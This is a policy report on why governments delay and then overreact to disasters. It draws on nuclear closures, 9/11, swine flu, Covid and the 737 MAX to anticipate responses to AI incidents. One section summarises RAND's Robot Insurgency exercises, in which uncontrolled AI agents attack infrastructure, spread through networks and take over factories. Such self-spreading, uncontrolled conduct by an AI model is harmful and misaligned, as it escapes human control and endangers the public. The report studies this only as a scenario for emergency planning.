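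Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example of a cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. Residents' fears led to evacuations and helped lead to a costly federal clean-up law in 1980, although Kuran and Sunstein considered the evidence of harm to health weak. Because they chose scares they thought were exaggerated, their cases show that cascades can mislead governments, but not how often this happens. A cascade can also spread justified fear, or false reassurance if companies and officials keep repeating that an incident was only a glitch.

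Cascades grow stronger when unrelated events happen close together. Someone sent anthrax through the US mail within weeks of September 11, and Birkland observes that having two shocks so close together was particularly unsettling, though only their timing clearly linked them. An ordinary software failure at a bank a week after an AI-caused blackout could have the same effect. Officials would then face demands to shut down AI systems that had nothing to do with either event.

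### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that a government grows during an emergency and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the emergency. New agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, courts approve measures that become precedents, and people get used to controls they once opposed. A power can also go unused until another emergency. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 because of the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks in 1933.

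This "ratchet effect" is hard to test on the size of government as a whole, because governments also grow for other reasons, such as the cost of pensions. Laws with a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, give a cleaner test. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. The result fits Higgs's theory, although lawmakers may have kept the powers because they found them useful.

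Preparedness has no such ratchet. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began to improve New Orleans's levees and planned to finish by 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and Katrina arrived first. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern, according to Healy and Malhotra. (The questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller.)

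Flood defences need money every year, while a legal power with no expiry date remains in force unless someone repeals it. This may explain why emergency powers outlast spending on protection. After an AI disaster, a government might therefore keep its new shutdown powers but let the laboratory that was supposed to inform their use run out of money.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that US leaders could foresee the forces behind shocks such as September 11 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. Predd also works on RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which let people rehearse responding to such a shock. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 players,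 given no preparation, act as the president's senior national security advisers. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asks them what the president should do.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official among 12 players, and another had 11 officials and no analysts.

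In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and they did not communicate.

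The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall China around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, and all the groups looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating possibly compromised data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

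Smith and colleagues recorded themes rather than votes, so there is no count of support for each option. The players doubted that the United States could carry out a general shutdown of connected machines, and asked how to switch off only the riskiest ones. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

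They listed many things they lacked, including a quick way to trace an attack, an inventory of vulnerable machines, backups for essential services, a response plan written in advance, and experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model, many of whom work for AI companies. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks that any plan would depend on.

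An exercise like this is good at finding gaps. If experienced officials ask which machines they can switch off and nobody at the table knows, the gap is probably real. The exercise also exposed a conflict between two responses that might each look sensible in a separate plan.

The RAND exercises are a poor guide to what a president would choose. The players faced no voters, no lawsuits and no company refusing to cooperate. RAND ran the exercise only four times and made small changes to the scenario between runs. It also decided that the AI agents would be responsible and that proof would arrive within a week, whereas in a real emergency the uncertainty might last for months. The exercises can't show that AI policy will develop through crises, because RAND assumed it would.

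### Would a visible disaster produce good regulation?

Some people who want stricter rules for AI expect a visible disaster to bring them about, and there are precedents. Congress had argued for more than a decade about liability for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The next year it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls. Experts had been warning about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina, and in 2006, after the storm, the state's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Even the response to September 11 included stronger cockpit doors and passenger screening, which addressed weaknesses the hijackers had exploited.

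In these cases, people broadly agreed on the cause, engineers already had a remedy, and lawmakers had the authority to require or fund it. A disaster can create the missing political will, but it can't create those other conditions in a few weeks.

If the only finished proposals address a different problem, lawmakers may pass them anyway. The AI bills of 2026 would be the most likely to pass after a disaster, whatever its cause. For example, if a criminal used a freely downloadable model to attack a hospital network, lawmakers could respond by pausing the training of larger models, which would leave the model used in the attack on thousands of computers.

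Lawmakers may also regulate whatever they have authority over. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and a shortage of youth programmes. Congress had limited authority over several of these, and according to Birkland, the laws that followed focused on harsher penalties and money for school security. After an attack by a foreign AI system, Congress might impose new duties on American developers because it has no power over the foreign one.

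Governments sometimes pass no new law because the harm is hard to see. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted a reactor's fuel but did no visible damage, and supporters of nuclear power told Congress that its layers of protection had worked. An AI company that stopped a runaway agent halfway through an attack could make the same argument, and might be right. Birkland cites research that dates the nuclear industry's political decline in the United States to at least five years before the accident, although many people believe the accident ended the industry's growth there.

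A disaster probably makes regulation more likely, but there is little reason to think it makes the regulation better. People who want good rules after a disaster would do well to draft them, estimate their costs and match them to particular causes beforehand. People who fear bad rules also have reason to prepare, since an expiry date is much easier to include in a draft than to add during a panic.

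### What the mechanisms predict

Together, these mechanisms predict a sequence that observers can check.

| Stage | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Before a visible disaster | Governments rely on cheap or voluntary measures and underfund preparation | A large, lasting budget for AI emergency teams and independent tests, with no disaster to prompt it |
| The first weeks | Officials choose conspicuous measures, and restrict systems that have no known link to the event | Narrow restrictions that officials widen or lift as evidence comes in |
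| The first year | Lawmakers pass proposals that existed before the disaster, without waiting for an investigation | New laws that follow an investigation and address the causes it found |
| After about two years | Spending on preparation falls, while most new legal powers remain | Powers that expire on schedule, and preparation that keeps its funding |

The theory that governments delay and then act drastically would be in serious doubt if several governments prepared well without a disaster, or if major AI disasters regularly led to careful, temporary measures. A single exception would be weak evidence against it, since none of these mechanisms works every time. If a disaster led to no law, supporters of the theory could always say afterwards that the event had not been visible enough. For a fair test, they would have to state in advance how many deaths, or how large a loss, they expect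 to be enough to prompt one.

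## Overreaction and underreaction in past emergencies

The definitions of overreaction and underreaction are hard to apply to real decisions, as emergencies outside AI show. Many of the best-known studies examine responses that critics consider excessive, such as closing nuclear power stations after an accident. Delay has also killed people, although the harm it causes is often harder to estimate.

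### Japan's reactor closures

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The authorities did not know which other plants had similar weaknesses. Operators stopped each reactor for its routine inspection, and officials then withheld permission to restart it. By May 2012, none of the country's 54 reactors was running, although the authorities had never ordered a general shutdown. Two ran again for about a year, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015.

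Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, at a cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of Japan's GDP. Household electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because higher prices led them to use less heating. They used monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014, and their main equation had this form:

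log(death rate) = a × cold hours + b × log(price) + c × cold hours × log(price) + controls

If c is positive, cold weather is deadlier when electricity is expensive. The study found that an extra hour below 0°C raised the death rate by 0.028%, compared with an hour at 15–19°C. A 10% price increase added about 0.01 percentage points to that effect. It also reduced electricity use by about 3%, which supports the study's explanation.

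Prices rose by an average of about 5.8% a year, which implies 320 extra deaths a year in these cities, or 1,280 between 2011 and 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be over 4,500 if the rest of the country had the same weather and habits.

That is a large assumption. The price effect appears only below 0°C, which occurs in 23% of hours in the sample's northernmost city but less than 1% in most of the others. Still, excluding the northern cities does not eliminate the effect. The estimate also attributes the whole price rise to the closures, although unrest in the Middle East helped keep oil prices high in those years.

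Judging the closures also requires knowing what they prevented. Neidell and colleagues compare their estimate of the deaths the closures caused with those from the accident itself, 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The closures came too late to prevent those deaths and could prevent only further accidents. If each further accident had killed as many people as the first, the closures would have had to prevent more than three accidents in four years to save as many lives as were lost because of them. This seems very unlikely, though the comparison leaves out displaced families, the cost of cleaning up, and the chance of a much worse accident near a big city.

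*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the first version of the study, concluded that stopping nuclear power had done "more harm than good". The revised version, published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021, has the same death figures but omits that conclusion. The change is right because the researchers never estimated how many accidents the closures prevented.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government asked people to save electricity. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that these campaigns raised deaths, mostly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Officials could have avoided some of those deaths without restarting any reactors, for example by telling older people to keep cool.

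### Germany's nuclear phase-out

The Fukushima accident revealed little about reactors in Germany, where large tsunamis are not a realistic danger. In May 2011, the government's reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. By then, Chancellor Angela Merkel had suspended the seven oldest reactors for three months. Her government had planned to keep nuclear power, but that summer it made the suspension permanent and set a 2022 deadline for closing all 17 reactors. According to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, the only politicians who opposed the plan wanted to close the reactors faster.

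Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They used hourly data from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model that predicts each power plant's output from conditions such as electricity demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable power. They then ran the model with and without the closures (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*).

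Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the electricity lost in Germany's nuclear phase-out. The phase-out cost €3–8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from coal shortened people's lives. The 2019 working paper gave higher figures of about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year. News articles still repeat the 1,100 deaths, which come from the same older estimate as the $12 billion.

The benefits of the phase-out were a lower risk of accidents and less radioactive waste. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger to think these benefits were worth the cost. A rough calculation supports this. If an accident would cost €500 billion, closures costing €3–8 billion a year would break even if they prevented an accident with a yearly probability of 0.6–1.6%. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and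 had two catastrophic accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.14% chance of such an accident each year, which is between a quarter and a twelfth of the break-even probability.

Judgments of Germany's 2011 decision depend heavily on the alternative it is compared with. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that the working paper addressed too narrow a question, since experts already knew that coal does more harm than nuclear power. He wanted to know how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out its reactors by about 2022, and Merkel's coalition had extended their lives only in 2010. The 2011 decision was a much smaller change from the 2002 plan than from the 2010 extension.

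Estimates of deaths vary for similar reasons. A 2025 preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, puts avoidable deaths at 5,800. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) puts them at 24,000 by March 2026, assuming that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity until 2023. A third estimate, published on State of the Planet (2019), is that Japan and Germany together could have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power.

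According to all of these estimates, the closures caused deaths, yet 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

### Flying and security after September 11

Hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, and nobody knew whether more attacks would follow. Many Americans stopped flying. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that some of them drove instead and died on the road. He estimated 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of passengers who died on the four planes. He later estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over a full year.

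According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, Americans drove nearly 3% more miles in each of the three months after the attacks. Traffic grew most on rural interstate highways, which suggests long journeys. Estimates of the extra road deaths depend on how many deaths one expects in a normal year. Other researchers, who used the trend from earlier in 2001, estimated 1,018 extra deaths in the same three months.

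*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* raises another criticism. An ecological fallacy is a mistaken conclusion about individuals drawn from group figures. National totals can show that people flew less, drove more and died more often on the road, but not that the people who died had given up a flight. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) partly answer this in *9/11, Act II* by showing that deaths rose most in the regions where driving rose most, though regional figures are still group figures.

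This pattern does not always hold. Spaniards avoided trains after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reports no increase in car travel or fatal accidents. It did find that Londoners used the Underground less after the 2005 bombings, and that cycling accidents increased.

These deaths followed from travellers' own choices, so they are not evidence of government overreaction. Airport security is a better test. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) estimated that baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and linked the resulting extra driving to about 130 road deaths in the last three months of 2002.

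John Mueller and Mark Stewart tested the security budget as a whole in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They estimated that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks. They assumed that the extra money reduced losses from terrorism by 45%, and asked how many attacks a year there would have to be for the spending to break even:

number of attacks = $75 billion ÷ (0.45 × loss per attack)

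Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in US homeland security spending after September 11 was excessive. If each attack caused $100 million in losses, as a successful version of the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing might have, the spending would be justified only if there would otherwise be 1,667 successful attacks a year. For attacks that each cost $200 billion, about the scale of September 11, the threshold would be five every six years.

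Nobody can observe the attacks that security measures deterred, so Mueller and Stewart calculate a threshold instead of guessing how many attacks there would have been. This doesn't address the possibility that a single nuclear attack could cost far more than $200 billion. Their test also covers the whole budget, which mixes good measures with bad ones. In an earlier study of aviation security, they estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while armed air marshals cost $180 million per life saved. The doors were a proportionate response to the attack, although it also prompted an overreaction elsewhere in the budget.

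### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In early 1976, an influenza virus from pigs infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's review of the episode for the US health department, reports that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2–20%. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

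Vaccination began in October. By mid-December, when the government stopped it, about 45 million people had received the vaccine. More than 500 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, and at least 25 died. Some would have fallen ill anyway, but the vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 450 in all. Sceptics suspected that doctors had found more cases among vaccinated people because they were looking for them, but a later analysis of cases in Michigan and Minnesota again found a higher risk.

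The swine flu virus found at Fort Dix in 1976 never caused an outbreak elsewhere, so the vaccination program prevented no pandemic. The decision to vaccinate still looks reasonable on the evidence available that March. Even if the probability of a pandemic was only 2%, a vaccine that prevented half the deaths would have saved an expected 1,160 lives, assuming the pandemic would have been as deadly as the one that began in 1957, which killed about 116,000 Americans. That benefit would have been many times greater than the harm from the vaccine's side effects, which nobody had predicted.

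By October, the southern hemisphere's flu season had passed without an outbreak of the virus. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize the government for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it, and for setting no point at which to reconsider. It could have stored the vaccine and waited for a sign that the virus was spreading. Officials had rejected this because they feared that influenza would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. That objection was serious in March but weaker by October, when a pandemic was much less likely.

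### Covid-19 restrictions

In March 2020, governments knew that Covid-19 was spreading quickly and had overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy. They did not know how many people had mild infections, or how far people would protect themselves without being told to. Most European countries and US states closed businesses and schools and ordered people to stay at home. (Export bans and border closures raise separate questions of coordination between countries.)

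Estimates of how many lives government orders saved during the COVID-19 pandemic differ by a factor of hundreds. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman et al., 2020) estimated that government measures prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. Its model assumed that transmission changed only when a government introduced a measure. If people had already begun to stay at home out of fear, the model attributed the effect to the next order. Infections also fell in Sweden, which had no general lockdown, and the model attributed most of the fall to a ban on large public events.

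Herby, Jonung and Hanke combined earlier studies that compared stricter measures with a policy of recommendations alone, which excludes the effect of voluntary caution. Their 2022 working paper estimated that the stricter measures reduced Covid-19 deaths in Europe and the United States by 0.2%. The 2023 version, *Did Lockdowns Work?*, raised the estimate to 3.2%, or about 10,000 lives in the spring of 2020, and a different method gave 10.7%. Critics objected to the choice of studies and to the heavy weight given to a few of them.

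Voluntary caution also contributes to the economic cost. *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used mobile phone data to compare visits to businesses on either side of boundaries where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by about 60%, but the orders explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Similarly, bank data show that spending fell by about 29% in Denmark, which closed much of its economy, and by 25% in Sweden, which did not.

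Blaming the orders for the whole recession while crediting voluntary caution with saving the lives uses two different comparisons, and so does the reverse. Using the same comparison for both does not mean the benefit was as small as the cost, because preventing one infection can also prevent later ones.

The same legal order can prevent many infections in one place and few in another, depending on how far voluntary caution has already slowed the spread. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others if nobody changed their behaviour. Voluntary caution reduces this number to 1.1, and a legal order reduces it further to 0.9. The order accounts for less than a tenth of the total reduction. But over the next ten rounds of infection, each existing case would lead to about 17.5 new cases without the order and 5.9 with it, so the order would prevent two thirds of them. If voluntary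 caution had already reduced the number to 0.7 and the order reduced it to 0.5, the order would prevent only about 1.3 new cases for each existing case over the same period.

Researchers also disagree about how to value the benefit in money. Many Covid-19 victims were old, and saving someone with ten years left is worth $10 million if every life is valued at that amount, but only $1 million if each year of life is valued at $100,000. Some studies also leave out later costs, such as lost schooling. Given this disagreement, the claim that lockdowns in general were an overreaction is no better supported than the claim that they saved millions of lives. The case is strongest against restrictions that officials kept after they had evidence of little benefit, such as playground closures.

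### The lost weeks of early 2020

China's government confirmed on January 20, 2020 that the new coronavirus was spreading between people, and closed off Wuhan three days later. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30. The United States and South Korea both found their first cases that month. South Korea approved a commercial test on February 4. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent faulty tests to laboratories, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own until February 29. Britain did not order people to stay at home until March 23.

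Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, estimated how many deaths would have been prevented if Americans had changed their behaviour a week earlier. The preprint put the figure at about 36,000 by early May, and the published version put it slightly lower. In 2025, Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry cited modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, almost half the total.

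These models assume that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when far fewer had died, and that may be wrong. The American model also counts voluntary caution together with legal orders, so it shows the harm from a late response by the public as well as the government. The delay avoided a week of lost business, but that gain may not have lasted. The British inquiry thought that earlier, milder measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

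The failure to test is the clearest case of underreaction, because we can judge it without knowing how people would have reacted to a lockdown. Suppose a testing programme cost $1 billion and prevented 1% of a $1 trillion loss. By the earlier decision rule, it would be worthwhile if the chance of a major epidemic were above 10%. After January 30, few epidemiologists would have put the chance lower than that.

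### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to give their pilots new instructions while Boeing changed the software. An internal FAA analysis, which a congressional committee made public a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

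On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA said it had no basis for doing the same, but grounded the model on March 13, after satellite data showed that the two crashed planes had followed similar paths.

The FAA's notorious three-day delay carried only a small risk. US airlines owned 72 of the planes, which would have made 1,080 flights in that time at five flights a day each. The model had crashed about three times per million flights, so the chance of a crash during the delay was roughly 1 in 300. With 150 people on board, the expected loss was about half a life. US regulators commonly value a life at about $10 million. By that measure, grounding the planes immediately would have been worthwhile if it cost less than about $23,000 per plane per day. The delay may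 have been a slight underreaction.

The FAA did much more harm in the four and a half months between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It relied on pilots to recognise the fault within seconds, and its first order to airlines did not name MCAS. It could have required simulator training immediately. The Ethiopian crew switched off the power to the plane's tail controls, as instructed, but could not recover.

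The FAA's own analysis had shown that the danger went beyond one badly maintained plane. This weakens the defense that investigators had also found maintenance and crew errors in the Lion Air crash and that nobody knew a second crash was coming, though these are fair reasons not to condemn every decision in hindsight. Congressional investigators blamed the agency's dependence on Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification for the FAA.

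The eventual grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion. The repairs would have taken a long time whenever they began, so the length and cost of the grounding were not reasons to delay it.

### Is there a bias towards overreaction?

These cases are famous, so they can't show how often governments make each mistake. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They judged only four to be real false alarms, including the 1976 vaccination. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists still disagreed about it. However, they assessed whether a danger existed, not whether the response was worth its cost, so Germany's phase-out might not count as a false alarm even if it was a serious overreaction.

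Some overreactions are also easier to study than underreactions. Before 2011, Japanese regions got between zero and 44% of their electricity from nuclear power, so Neidell and colleagues could compare regions where the nuclear closures raised electricity prices a lot with regions where they did not. Nobody can compare the United States in early 2020 with a version of the country that had working coronavirus tests. Underreactions that end in disaster usually lead to an inquiry, which makes them easier to study, but when a government ignores a serious warning and nothing happens, few people hear of it.

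To measure whether governments tend to overreact or underreact, researchers would need a list of warnings drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as a list of every new influenza strain that worried experts. They could then judge each response on the evidence available at the time. Without such a list, the record does not support a general claim either way.

The Fukushima nuclear accident shows that underreaction and overreaction can occur in the same emergency. In 2008, the plant's owner calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea, but it did not build higher defences. After a tsunami caused meltdowns there in 2011, Japan stopped all its reactors, which cost much more than a sea wall would have. This fits the pattern of delay followed by drastic action, although the owner was a private company and regulators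 had failed to press it.

### What carries over to AI

When a government restricts something useful, people replace it, sometimes with something worse. Germany burned coal in place of nuclear power, and American travellers drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks. If a government suspends an AI model, its users could move to another within minutes, perhaps to a downloadable model with weaker safeguards. Officials should estimate where users will go before they issue the order, because this affects both how much damage the order does and how much harm it prevents.

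Governments should also decide how a restriction will end. Germany's three-month reactor suspension became permanent, and Japan's reactors stayed closed while operators waited for permission to restart. The FAA, by contrast, told Boeing what changes to make and let its planes fly again once it had made them. An order restricting an AI model could likewise specify the tests the model must pass before the restriction is lifted.

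The swine flu case is a reason for governments to separate preparing a shutdown from ordering one. A government can draft the order, test the technical steps and find backups for hospitals without switching anything off. This is like making the vaccine before deciding whether to give it, and officials can do it on weaker evidence than they would need to order the shutdown.

The 737 MAX is probably the closest comparison to a catastrophic AI incident. Thousands of customers may use copies of the same AI model, so two similar failures in different places are strong evidence that all the other copies have the same flaw. An AI regulator would also depend on the developer for much of its information, as the FAA depended on Boeing.

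The risk from the 737 MAX was roughly the same each day, so the FAA could wait for satellite data without adding much risk. A program that copied itself would spread more like a virus. If the number of copies doubled every three days, there would be five times as many after a week. Officials who receive an alarm should therefore find out early whether the harm is growing, since this determines how long they can safely wait for better evidence.

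The calculations for reactors and aircraft also relied on data from thousands of reactor-years and hundreds of thousands of flights. No comparable record exists for frontier models, which change every few months. One model's failure rate may be a poor guide to its successor's, so an official who used these methods on AI would have to accept a much wider range of estimates.

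## Coordination failure between governments and agencies

A coordination failure leaves all the parties worse off than they could have been by sharing information or acting together. A government can contribute to one even when its decision is sound for itself, because other governments and agencies are deciding at the same time. Such failures can happen when a government withholds information, when nobody knows who is in charge within a country, or when governments take measures that undermine one another.

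After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union withheld the news until the evening of April 28, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Chinese laboratories had decoded the new coronavirus's genome by January 2, 2020, but nobody published it until January 11, which delayed work on tests in other countries.

Authority was unclear in Britain in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide within a day. It encrypted files in about a third of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time, according to a chapter on past crises by the think tank Chatham House. The trusts had no way of knowing whether shutting down was wise, though in a few cases it may have been.

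Better reporting helps when information is missing, and naming a decision-maker helps when it is unclear who has authority. Incompatible measures are harder to prevent, because two governments may fully know each other's plans and still do better by acting alone.

### Pausing together or alone

Suppose that two states each have to decide whether to pause their most advanced AI systems after an alarm. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for State A, then for State B. (They are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.)

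| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game. Both states like a joint pause best, but a state that pauses alone gets the worst result. Let r be the probability, in A's view, that B will pause. A's expected payoffs are:

pause: 4 × r + 0 × (1 − r) = 4r

continue: 3 × r + 2 × (1 − r) = 2 + r

Pausing is at least as good as continuing if 4r ≥ 2 + r, or r ≥ 2/3, so a state should pause only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to pause. If each thinks the chance is 50%, both will continue and get 2, although each would get 4 if both paused.

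A promise to pause may not raise r by much. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a game like this one, a player who intends to continue still gains if the other pauses (3 instead of 2), so it would promise to pause just as an honest player would. In laboratory experiments, Gary Charness found in 2000 that people who promised to cooperate mostly did so. But his players had only small sums at stake, and states have more reason to bluff. A state would be more convincing if it did something the other could observe, such as cutting the power to a large data centre.

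Suppose that continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it would give a state a decisive lead. The expected payoff from continuing becomes 5r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 3r. Pausing would be at least as good only if 4r ≥ 2 + 3r, or r ≥ 2, which is impossible because r is a probability. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and get 2. Assurance is no longer enough, because a state would continue even if it were certain the other would pause.

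The states would have to change the payoffs. If breaking a joint pause carried an expected penalty of more than 1, the game would become an assurance game again. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed 2. Repetition can also help. If each state stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated, cheating yields 5 once and 2 in every later round, while cooperating yields 4 every time. Cooperating is then at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is at least one third. But this gives a government little reason to cooperate if it expects the winner of the AI race to have no need of another round.

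Much of the argument about whether rivals can agree on AI is about which of these games they are playing. An escaped AI agent that attacks networks everywhere looks like the assurance game, since neither side gains much by letting it run. A pause in training larger models looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, at least to officials who expect a decisive advantage. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes both the United States and China as seeking such an advantage. It adds that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its training processes or to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If so, the inspections needed to escape the dilemma are among the hardest things to agree on.

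### The 2010 ash cloud

In April 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull blew ash across Europe. Ash can melt inside jet engines and stop them, as it did to all four engines of a British Airways plane near Java in 1982. The international guidance for airlines was to avoid ash altogether, and it set no safe concentration. Britain's weather service forecast where the ash would go, and each country decided whether to close its own airspace.

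By April 18, airlines had cancelled about 63,000 flights. European transport ministers did not confer until the next day, the fifth day of the closures, when they agreed to divide the airspace into zones by the amount of ash. Britain's regulator then adopted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, which engine manufacturers accepted. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights in all, affecting some 10 million passengers, and lost about $1.7 billion in revenue.

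Reopening airspace resembled an assurance game, because a country gains little by opening its own if its neighbours keep theirs closed. If a flight must cross five countries and each independently has an 80% chance of being open, the whole route is open only 33% of the time.

The first closures were probably right. A 2011 study of the ash found that particles from the early days were unusually hard and sharp. The failure was that engine makers, regulators and ministers took almost a week to agree on an ash limit they could have discussed years earlier. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, airlines cancelled only about 900 of 90,000 planned flights. Europe had set up a crisis cell for aviation by then, but the second eruption was also shorter and its ash fell out of the air faster, so better coordination explains only part of the improvement.

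### Export bans and border closures in 2020

Germany banned the export of masks and other protective equipment on March 4, 2020. Italy, which then had Europe's worst Covid-19 outbreak, had asked its European partners for masks. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that restricted exports of medical goods or other products because of the pandemic.

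An export ban keeps masks at home, but it also gives other countries a reason to withhold the filters, fabric and ventilator parts that the first country imports. When every government does this, masks and ventilators may not reach the places where they would save the most lives. The European Union reduced the problem on March 15 by requiring permits for exports from the bloc as a whole, and Germany and France then relaxed their restrictions on sales to other members. This made it easier for Italy to get supplies, but it didn't help Serbia, which is outside the Union.

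Poland introduced health checks at its border on March 15, and within three days lorries on the German side were waiting in a queue up to 60 kilometres long. Some were carrying food and medical supplies. The European Commission responded with "green lanes" for freight, where a crossing was supposed to take no more than 15 minutes. Poland's checks were compatible with Germany's need for supplies, but nobody had worked out beforehand how to combine them.

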